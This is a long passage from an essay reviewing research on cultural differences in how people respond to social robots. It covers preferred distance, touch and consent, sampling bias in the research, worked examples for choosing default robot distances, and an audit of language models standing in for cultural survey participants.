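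The results for Middle Eastern participants in the Waterloo thesis and for Spaniards in the laptop test also contradicted Hall's predictions. Five predictions are too few to estimate a general failure rate, especially since three of them were tested on largely the same 24 people. But their results give a designer no reason to use Hall's list to set a robot's distance.

Later accounts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Arab participants left about as much space between the robots as the other group did, but Lim and colleagues write in their review that the Arab participants put the robots closer to each other as well as to themselves. Lim and colleagues also link the Chinese preference for closer robots to collectivism, whereas Joosse and colleagues had linked it to contact culture. Because the result fits either theory, it gives little support to one over the other.

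Hofstede's scores have also led to failed predictions. *We Shape Our Tools and Thereafter They Shape Us* (Başer, Kozak and Büyükbeşe, 2025) cites a survey about robo-advisers, which are programs that give investment advice. In the United States and Britain, other people's opinions had more influence on whether participants intended to use a robo-adviser than they did in Portugal. The scores predict the opposite, because Portugal is less individualist and people in individualist countries are expected to care less about what others think of their choices.

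### Wording, touch and distance

These studies don't show that culture matters more for wording or touch than for distance. Among differences published with a measure of spread, the largest was in how close Arabs and Germans stood to the robots, at about 0.85 standard deviations. That estimate is very imprecise, though, and the difference disappeared when the robots approached the people. In the chocolate experiment, language group explained about 9% of the variation in how warm the robot seemed, equivalent to a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups. Designing a robot's touch for the wrong culture changed approval by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

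Another distinction fits the results better. Cultural differences tended to be larger when people had to understand a signal than when they only had to tolerate something. Chinese and Belgian participants were much better at reading touches designed for their own culture, but their approval changed little. Egyptians with no experience of Japan saw a much bigger difference in the greeting robots' English than in their gestures. In another experiment in Lim and colleagues' review, 101 people labelled emotions on a robot's face, and Westerners and Asians were each better than the other group at reading faces with their own group's features.

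In at least one exception, French and Japanese participants were about equally good at recognising emotions from the way a humanoid walked, although the French felt warmer towards the robot. People may recognise a sad walk without learning a local convention, whereas they have to learn words and greetings. None of these experiments was designed to test this distinction, so it is only a suggestion.

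Some differences may have little to do with robots. Evers and colleagues asked 67 Americans and 68 Chinese people to consider working with either a robot or a human assistant. The Americans said they would trust and obey both kinds of assistant more than the Chinese participants did. If the study had included only the robot, this could have looked like a difference in attitudes to robots.

### Differences between groups and between individuals

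One way to compare the studies is by how much of the variation in people's answers their group accounts for. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by d standard deviations, the share of the total variation that lies between the groups is:

d² / (d² + 4)

For the Arabs and Germans, d is 0.85, which gives about 15%. The next table compares this with the other available figures.

| Preference or judgement | Groups | Share of variation between groups |
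|---|---|---|
| How near an approaching figure may come | 43 countries | About 26% |
| Kinds of touch people use with a partner | 45 countries | 24% |
| Importance of feeling connected to an AI system | European Americans, African Americans, Chinese | 17% |
| Where to stand beside two small robots | Arabs, Germans | About 15% |
| Kinds of touch people use with friends | 45 countries | About 14% |
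| Warmth of a robot that brings bad news | Language groups | About 9% |
| How threatening a cleaning robot looks | Germany, Japan | About 6% |
| Importance of control over an AI system | European Americans, African Americans, Chinese | 5% |
| Acceptance of cleaning robots | Germany, Japan | About 1% |
| Where on the body other people may touch | Japan, Britain | 0.4% |

If a robot used each country's exact average instead of the worldwide one, its typical error would shrink by only 14%, even with the 26% share in the first row, because √(1 − 0.26) is about 0.86. With a share of 15%, the error would shrink by 8%, and with 5%, by less than 3%.

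These figures probably understate how much groups matter, because some of the variation within a group comes from people answering inconsistently, not from real differences between individuals. Measuring the same people repeatedly would show how much of that variation is noise.

### Other influences on distance

A robot's size, posture and arm position can each change how far people stand from it by roughly as much as Arabs and Germans differ in the distance they keep. A designer can adjust these for all users without knowing their culture.

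A single distance for each country is too simple, because comfort also depends on where the robot passes. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human when Passed by a Robot* reports an experiment in which a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot passed people on different sides. People were more comfortable when the robots kept farther away, and less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than in front. A robot that keeps to the national average distance but passes behind someone may therefore bother them more than one that passes a little closer in front.

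Researchers have paid less attention to the setting, according to a literature review cited in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*. In that study, Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues tested whether room size and the load on people's working memory affect how near a robot can come before people feel uncomfortable. Both could easily differ between laboratories in two countries, and a researcher who didn't control them could mistake their effects for cultural differences.

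Experience with robots may matter too, at least for people's attitudes. Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people from seven national groups, including owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo. Owners had more positive attitudes to robots than non-owners, even after the researchers accounted for nationality, but people who buy a robot dog probably liked robots already. Americans had the most positive attitudes of the seven groups.

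In *Culture shock in the robot age*, Cross points out that culture is hard to separate from exposure. People in Japan see many robots in public places, and the governments of Japan and South Korea support the development of social robots. If a Japanese participant stands closer to a robot than a German does, the reason could be a Japanese norm about space or greater familiarity with robots. A study could separate the two by comparing people in both countries who have had equal contact with robots.

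### Who took part

Cross was also a co-author of the review of 50 studies, which aimed to cover all published research on cultural differences in people's responses to robots. About two thirds of the studies in its table included people from Japan or the United States. Latin America and Africa are especially poorly represented. The only Latin Americans listed by country in the table are 66 Argentinians in Joosse and colleagues' survey and 21 Mexicans in Bartneck and colleagues'. The Africans whose countries the review names were from Egypt, Tunisia, Libya and Sudan.

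Robot research in general has the same problem. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?*, examined 827 studies from the field's main conference between 2006 and 2022. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Among the locations they could identify, 75% were in Western countries. Of the 31 countries, all had high incomes except India, Lebanon, China and Mexico.

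Only 74 of the 827 studies reported participants' nationalities, and 68 of these gave numbers. Of the 9,977 people in those 68 studies, 79% were from Western countries and 64% were American. Seaborn and colleagues measured representation by dividing each country's share of participants by its share of the world's population, so a score of 1 means proportional representation. The United States scored about 15 and India 0.1, so an American was roughly 150 times as likely as an Indian to be among the participants. South Africa scored 1.36, but all 103 South Africans were in one study.

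Recruiting in more countries won't necessarily bring in a wider range of people. Of the 270 studies that clearly reported education, 239 had highly educated participants and 21 included people with little education. The proportion of studies with highly educated participants was similar in Western and non-Western countries. Comparing students in Michigan and Tokyo might show smaller differences than comparing farmers or retired people from the United States and Japan.

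The problem extends beyond robots. Linxen (2021) found that 73% of the findings at a leading conference on human–computer interaction came from Western participants, although Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population.

Virtual reality could make it easier to test the same robot in many places, but researchers have rarely used it that way so far. Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler (2026) reviewed 33 studies of social robots in virtual or augmented reality in *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses*. They report that almost none of the researchers were from the Global South and that few participants were from non-Western cultures. Most participants were university students, and most sessions took place in university laboratories.

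### Whether the results would repeat

Lim and colleagues warn that small samples and inconsistent methods make it hard to generalise. Their 50 studies had a median of about 110 participants, and the smallest compared the brain activity of one Japanese person and one Chinese person.

If a study of that size has 55 people from each of two countries, and the true averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, it has only about an 18% chance of finding a significant difference. Any significant difference it did find would be at least 0.37 standard deviations, nearly twice the true one. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published differences will be too large, and many repeat studies will fail to find them.

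Like the experiments on hints, the two video experiments on greetings share an author, Trovato, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Another team might recruit differently or write less obvious hints. Riek, Gunes and colleagues write that reproducibility became a theme of the field's main conference in 2020, partly because how much people like a robot can vary a lot with its design. A repeat with a different robot may therefore fail even if the original result was sound, so the first repeat should use the same robot model.

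Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 3,500 people in ten countries chat with a text chatbot. Making the chatbot more humanlike didn't increase trust overall in the six countries where they tested this. Some humanlike versions raised self-reported trust in Brazil and one lowered it in Japan, but the researchers treat these national results as exploratory because only about 100 people used each version in each country.

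### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

Most of these studies treat nationality as culture, which assumes that each person belongs to one culture and that people from the same country share it. An Egyptian engineer who has worked in Osaka for ten years fits neither assumption. Researchers would count her as Egyptian or Japanese depending on whether they grouped people by passport or residence. Lim and colleagues suggest studying people who have lived abroad, such as exchange students, to find out how a second culture changes what they want from robots.

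People within a country also differ by class, region and age. In a survey of 27,801 people in 28 European countries, younger people and educated men living in cities tended to be more open to robots that care for older people. In the United Arab Emirates, people without a college degree viewed an Arabic-speaking robot more favourably than graduates did. If one country's sample consists of students and another's of shoppers, researchers may mistake a difference in education for one in culture. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, treating a convenient sample as typical of a country also leaves out groups that researchers have historically neglected.

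Norms can also change faster than the scores researchers use to describe them. Başer and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Turkey, where Hofstede's scores would suggest wariness of robots, and found positive attitudes. They argue that digital technology spreads habits of consumption across borders and weakens national norms. They may be right, but they surveyed only one country at one time. The scores may never have predicted Turkish attitudes to robots, or the sample may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

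The main defence of using nationality is that it predicts some preferences. In the 42-country survey, the distance people wanted from strangers varied far more by country than by sex or age. If people in one city let robots come closer, a delivery company can use that fact without knowing whether the cause is an old custom or a year of seeing delivery robots. The cause matters when the company wants to apply the result elsewhere, because people who emigrate might keep a custom but gradually lose their familiarity with local robots.

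Nationality should be a better guide to conventions that people have to share than to preferences they can set for themselves. Greetings in an unfamiliar language fail with almost everyone, and people who keep to different sides of a corridor get in each other's way, but neighbours can want different distances from a robot without causing each other trouble. For many shared conventions, though, the robot's location matters more than the nationality of the person in front of it. A Japanese visitor who keeps left in a busy German corridor will meet people coming the other way, and so will a robot that keeps left to suit the visitor.

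## Choosing defaults for people nobody has studied

A hospital might buy a robot for a town where no researcher has asked how close a robot should come. The robot still needs a default, which is how it behaves before it knows anything about the person it is meeting. Many places are like this town, including some in well-studied countries, because national categories miss smaller social groups, as Seaborn and colleagues point out.

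### Five ways to choose a distance

The designer could start from the average of the groups that researchers have sampled. If nothing sets the town apart from those groups, that is the best available guess at the town's average. But about half of people want more room than the average. For some behaviour, an average also makes no sense. Pedestrians tend to keep left in Japan and right in the United States, so a robot that averaged the two would drive down the middle of the corridor.

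Copying the nearest sampled country's figure unchanged is more accurate than using the overall average only if the correlation between neighbours is above 0.5. Neighbours often share a language, a religion or a climate, but their figures can still differ widely. In Sorokowska and colleagues' 42-country survey, neighbouring Austria and Hungary were near opposite ends of the ranking, with at least 200 people in each sample.

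A cautious margin means the robot starts farther away than the average preferred distance. This protects the people who mind closeness most, and anyone who finds the robot too distant can usually step forward. If the margin is too large, people can't hear the robot or take anything from its hand.

A robot that asks first can learn a person's preference directly, without any theory of culture. Asking fails when people don't understand the question, can't answer, or agree out of politeness, and a robot can't ask everyone it passes in a corridor.

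Brief calibration on site means letting the robot approach a few residents and recording where each stops it. The measurements then come from the robot that will be used, in the building where it will work. But staff usually test whoever is willing, and volunteers may be more at ease with robots than the residents who stay away.

### Combining the options

Partial pooling combines a group's own data with the average of other groups, weighted by how much data the group has. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the sampled groups prefer 100 cm on average. Group averages have a standard deviation of 15 cm around that figure, and people within a group have a standard deviation of 30 cm around their group's average. For a random person from a new group, the two combine:

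√(15² + 30²) ≈ 33.5 cm

The designer also has to decide how much worse it is to be too close than too far. Suppose each centimetre too close costs four times as much as each centimetre too far. Let F be the share of people who already have all the room they want. Moving the robot back another centimetre costs 1 for each of them and saves 4 for each of the others, so it should keep moving back until the two balance:

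F × 1 = (1 − F) × 4, which gives F = 0.8

The best start is therefore the 80th percentile, the distance at which 80% of people have at least as much room as they want. On a bell curve, that is 0.84 standard deviations above the average:

100 + 0.84 × 33.5 ≈ 128 cm

Now suppose ten residents stop the robot at an average of 80 cm. An average of ten people has a variance of 30² / 10 = 90 from chance alone, while the variance between groups is 15² = 225. The weight on the local data is:

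225 / (225 + 90) ≈ 0.71

The new estimate of the group's average is 0.71 × 80 + 0.29 × 100, or about 86 cm. That estimate is still uncertain by about 8 cm, which raises the combined spread from 30 to 31 cm. The default becomes 86 + 0.84 × 31, or about 112 cm.

The table shows the average penalty for each option in this invented world, where 1 is the penalty for being one centimetre too far away.

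| Starting rule | Average cost per person |
|---|---|
| Average of an unrelated neighbouring group | 73 |
| Average of all sampled groups | 67 |
| 80th percentile (128 cm) | 47 |
| 80th percentile, adjusted after testing ten residents | 43 |
| 80th percentile, with the group's average known exactly | 42 |
| Asking each person, with a typical error of 10 cm | 13 |

Adding the margin helps far more than knowing the group does, because people differ more within groups than between them. Surveying ten residents gives about 70% of the benefit of a perfect local survey. Asking each person works much better than using the margin or knowing the group, though the table doesn't include the annoyance of being asked.

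### How realistic the numbers are

The 42 country averages span about 60 cm. A random sample of 42 from a bell curve usually spans about 4.4 standard deviations, so the standard deviation between countries is probably near 14 cm, close to the invented 15. Sorokowska and colleagues' main article doesn't report the standard deviation within countries, but the standard error of its estimate for age implies very roughly 40 cm. With 14 and 40 cm, the robot would start at 136 cm and move to 124 cm after the same ten residents answered, because ten answers are weaker evidence about a group whose members vary more.

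These figures are distances people marked on paper for talking to a human stranger, so they are better for comparing the sizes of the two spreads than for deciding where a robot should stop.

The four-to-one ratio, which treats standing too close as four times as bad as standing too far away, is a judgement that no survey can supply. If both errors are equally bad, the robot in the invented example should start at 100 cm. At nine to one, it should start at 143 cm. A higher ratio might suit patients in bed, who can't step back.

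The weakest assumption is that the new group resembles a random draw from the sampled ones. Researchers study the people they can reach, and whatever kept a group out of their samples, such as poverty or distance from a university, may also affect how much room its members want. If unsampled groups preferred 120 cm on average, a robot at 128 cm would be too close for 40% of people instead of 20%.

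The designer can allow for this by assuming that groups differ more than the data suggest. Doubling the spread between groups to 30 cm raises the starting distance to 136 cm, which is more cautious, and raises the weight on the ten residents from 71% to 91%, so the robot adapts faster to local people. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* similarly recommends that a navigation system represent its uncertainty about social norms in general instead of settling on one interpretation.

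### When distance looks like coldness

A robot that keeps its distance out of caution may seem unfriendly or look as if it is avoiding someone. Sorokowska and colleagues cite experiments in which participants perceived a higher temperature when other people were physically close and a lower one when they were socially excluded. They also cite research in which standing closer conveyed dominance, so closeness can seem overbearing as well as warm.

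None of that research involved robots. Eresha and colleagues found no clear difference in how cold their robots seemed at 65 and 85 cm, but the study was small and didn't test distances close to 128 cm.

The insult would be worse if the robot kept its distance only from people it couldn't classify, and the calculation gives little reason to single them out. For a well-studied group that averages exactly 100 cm, the 80th percentile is 125 cm, so the lack of research adds only 3 cm. A designer can use one starting distance for everybody.

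The robot can also let the person choose the final distance by stopping, greeting them and inviting them to come closer. If the person is in bed, the robot can ask whether to move closer.

The right distance also depends on the job. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) write that a delivery robot should arguably stay farther from people than a guide robot, and that people and robots have to accept less room in a lift.

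### Permission before affective touch

Designers can't use a percentile to decide whether a robot should touch someone. A person who would have liked the robot at 100 cm loses little if it stops at 112 cm, but any amount of stroking is too much for someone who wants none.

Weighing benefits against harms favours asking, even when most people would say yes. In another invented example, a comforting pat is worth 1 to someone who wants it and −4 to someone who doesn't, and being asked is worth −0.1. If 70% of people want the pat, touching without asking gives 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 per person, while asking first gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Touching without asking is better only if more than 97.5% would welcome the touch. No study of robots has found that much agreement about affective touch. Even if one did, the pleasure of the majority wouldn't obviously justify touching the others against their will.

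Never offering touch also has a drawback. *Mirror Skin* (2025) cites studies in which touch from a robot increased comfort and trust and reduced stress. *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (2022) describes a video experiment in which people rated a robot's social performance more highly when it touched someone. If the robot asks before touching, people who want these benefits can still have them.

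When a task requires touch, the robot should explain what it is about to do and give the person time to object. *Mirror Skin* presents one way to show this, using the robot's skin as a mirror-like display of where it will touch. Someone who stays still after the warning has not necessarily given permission, because they may be frightened or may not have understood the display.

Consent can be hard to judge even in ordinary service. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) asks when a robot waiter should take a diner's plate, and argues that findings about human–robot interaction won't generalise well unless researchers study consent directly. A robot might reasonably presume consent to catch somebody who is falling, but the same reasoning doesn't justify stroking someone's arm.

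People may also say yes to something they don't understand or don't want. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that meaningful consent is hard to obtain in dementia care. It also describes an "illusion of informed consent" in factories, where workers may formally agree to share a space with robots without understanding what that involves. In a group where refusing a polite request is rude, a designer should expect some unwilling agreement. The robot can make refusal easier by offering alternatives ("Shall I hold your hand or just stay here?") and by stopping at any sign of withdrawal.

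Asking the individual for permission is itself a cultural custom. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* notes a Western bias in research on robot ethics and cites a framework by Mark Coeckelbergh, based on the African philosophy of Ubuntu, that puts relationships ahead of individuals. Some families may expect a daughter or an elder to speak for a patient. The robot can include them in the conversation, but if the patient pulls an arm away, a relative's approval shouldn't override that.

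### Giving way without getting stuck

The robot can use the same right-of-way default with everybody, letting people go first and asking politely when it has a good reason for priority.

A fixed minimum distance can fail in a crowd. A robot 50 cm wide that has to keep 128 cm from everybody needs a gap of more than 3 m to pass between two people, and few corridors are that wide. Marpally and colleagues warn that a fixed minimum distance can cause the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot finds no acceptable path and stops. The 128 cm is a distance for conversation, so a designer should set the distance for passing separately.

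A stopped robot can also be in the way. If it waits in the doorway, it blocks everyone behind it. Francis and colleagues compare such situations to a four-way junction where every driver waits for the others. They suggest that somebody take the initiative, and give the example of a robot that invites a person to enter a lift first. The robot still defers, but it ends the standoff. Moving to one side before waiting also helps.

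A hospital should decide in advance which deliveries justify more assertiveness, so that the robot doesn't deliver lunch as assertively as the emergency drug in Francis and colleagues' example.

No default is the cautious choice for which side a robot should pass people on. As Francis and colleagues point out, left is no safer than right until people expect one of them, so someone has to check the local habit first.

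### Guessing culture from appearance

It is a poor idea to have a robot guess people's culture from their faces or clothes and load matching settings. Seaborn and colleagues define race by distinct physical features, and ethnicity by shared cultural backgrounds, which can include language and religion. A robot can't work out from the skin colour its camera records where someone grew up or what they think about handshakes.

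Guesses that someone belongs to a small group will also often be wrong. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 visitors belong to a group, and a program classifies 90% of people correctly. It picks out 45 of the 50, but also 95 of the other 950. About two thirds of the people who get the group's settings don't belong to the group.

Even this invented example is too optimistic if the program is more accurate for some people than for others. Seaborn and colleagues recall that the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini demonstrated that a face-recognition program failed to detect her face, because she is Black, but easily detected a white mask.

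A correct guess would help little. In the pooling example, knowing a group's average exactly reduced the loss from the cautious start by only about 11%. That small benefit has to be weighed against the harm to visitors who see a robot bow to them, or keep away from them, because of how they look.

People can instead tell the robot what it needs to know. A visitor who selects Arabic on a screen wants the robot to speak Arabic, but hasn't said how close it should stand.

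### Language models as substitute participants

It would be convenient if a language model could answer for people whom no researcher has interviewed. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested something close to this. They asked four models to act as robots that could help only one side first, in situations involving three kinds of choice:

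- many people or few, such as three dementia patients or one
- a younger person or an older one, such as a child or a grandparent who are both upset
- a person of higher status or lower status, such as a chief executive or a homeless patient who both need a rehabilitation session

Each model answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. The researchers tested nine situations with four kinds of prompt and repeated every combination 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

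They compared the answers with the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. All four countries leaned towards the many, the young and people of higher status, but to different degrees. Ng and Kasneci wanted to know whether the models ranked the countries in the right order. For each pair of countries, they checked whether the one with the stronger human preference also got the stronger preference from the model. Their score is:

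τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The models scored 0.086, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no overall tendency to get the order right. Across 864 pairs, they got only about 74 more right than wrong.

The models did worse for the two Asian countries. About 31% of the English results and 32% of the Spanish ones tracked the differences between countries and kept the preference in the right direction, compared with 19% for Chinese and 17% for Japanese. The models also gave conflicting answers. In the English status dilemmas, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person 3% of the time on average and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so 90% of the time, so changing supplier could change whom a hospital's robot helps first.

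The prompts made a large difference:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| No mention of the country | 0.05 |
| Country named | 0.05 |
| Country named, with step-by-step reasoning | −0.08 |
| Country named, with reasoning and contrasting cultural examples | 0.32 |

The last prompt worked best because it supplied some of the answer. Ng and Kasneci based its examples on each country's results in the Moral Machine Experiment. The examples described what people there tended to prefer and noted that some might choose otherwise. Nobody can write such examples for an unstudied population without first finding out what its members prefer. Even with the examples, the models became worse at tracking how countries differ in choosing between saving more people and saving fewer.

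As in Xu and colleagues' test with household situations, the models' answers also varied too little to stand in for a population. In 52% of the combinations of model, situation, country and prompt, the model gave the same answer all 100 times. If simulated residents all asked for 100 cm, the 80th percentile would also be 100 cm, leaving no cautious margin.

The audit used only one situation for each kind of choice in each of three settings, and helping someone first isn't the same as sparing them in a crash. The option with more people, younger people or higher-status people always came first, so a tendency to choose the first option could affect the results. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by subtracting the same amount from every result. That can hardly change the order of countries, so it wouldn't reveal a tendency that was stronger in one language than another.

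The four models are also old, and the audit didn't cover distance or touch. Newer models may do better, but a designer can only check a model's answers about a group against the group's own, and nobody has collected those from an unstudied group. A model could still help to draft and translate the questions that staff put to the ten residents.

### What guidelines and standards require

The eighth principle in Francis and colleagues' guidelines is that a robot should behave properly in its current context, which includes culture. Context can change how much weight the other principles get, among them safety, comfort and politeness. Francis and colleagues don't give settings for any culture, and they report that earlier reviews of cultural norms in social robotics concluded that the subject needs more work. They advise researchers to describe the intended context, including its culture, well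 enough for others to judge whether a result applies to them.

Safety standards give less guidance. The main international standard for robots of this kind is ISO 13482, and its current edition dates from 2014. BSI, the British standards body, tells consumers that this edition doesn't cover ethical issues. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the new edition, has headings on mental stress, physical contact and autonomous decisions, but none on culture. Its scope is primarily human safety. By mid-2026, a final draft was in the approval phase.

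According to a footnote in the 2024 draft, manufacturers should consider whether other standards' figures for human bodies and movements apply to the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. It would make sense to ask the same about preferred distances when those users come from unstudied groups.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the revision of the standard leaves open whose behaviour counts as normal, including whose gait sets the baseline and whose idea of acceptable risk goes into the requirements. In Lee's view, a committee has to choose, but it can do so openly and include the people affected. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, yet the groups that write the standard don't systematically include them.

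Work on future standards also draws on narrow evidence. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that people's reactions to a robot depend heavily on their background, culture and experience. Its chapter on human–robot interaction draws on 50 survey responses and 12 interviews from a US study.

Until a standard covers the subject, manufacturers could follow Francis and colleagues' advice and publish where each default came from. A hospital that read "128 cm, from adults in six countries, with a robot 1.2 m tall" would know what to check before switching the robot on.
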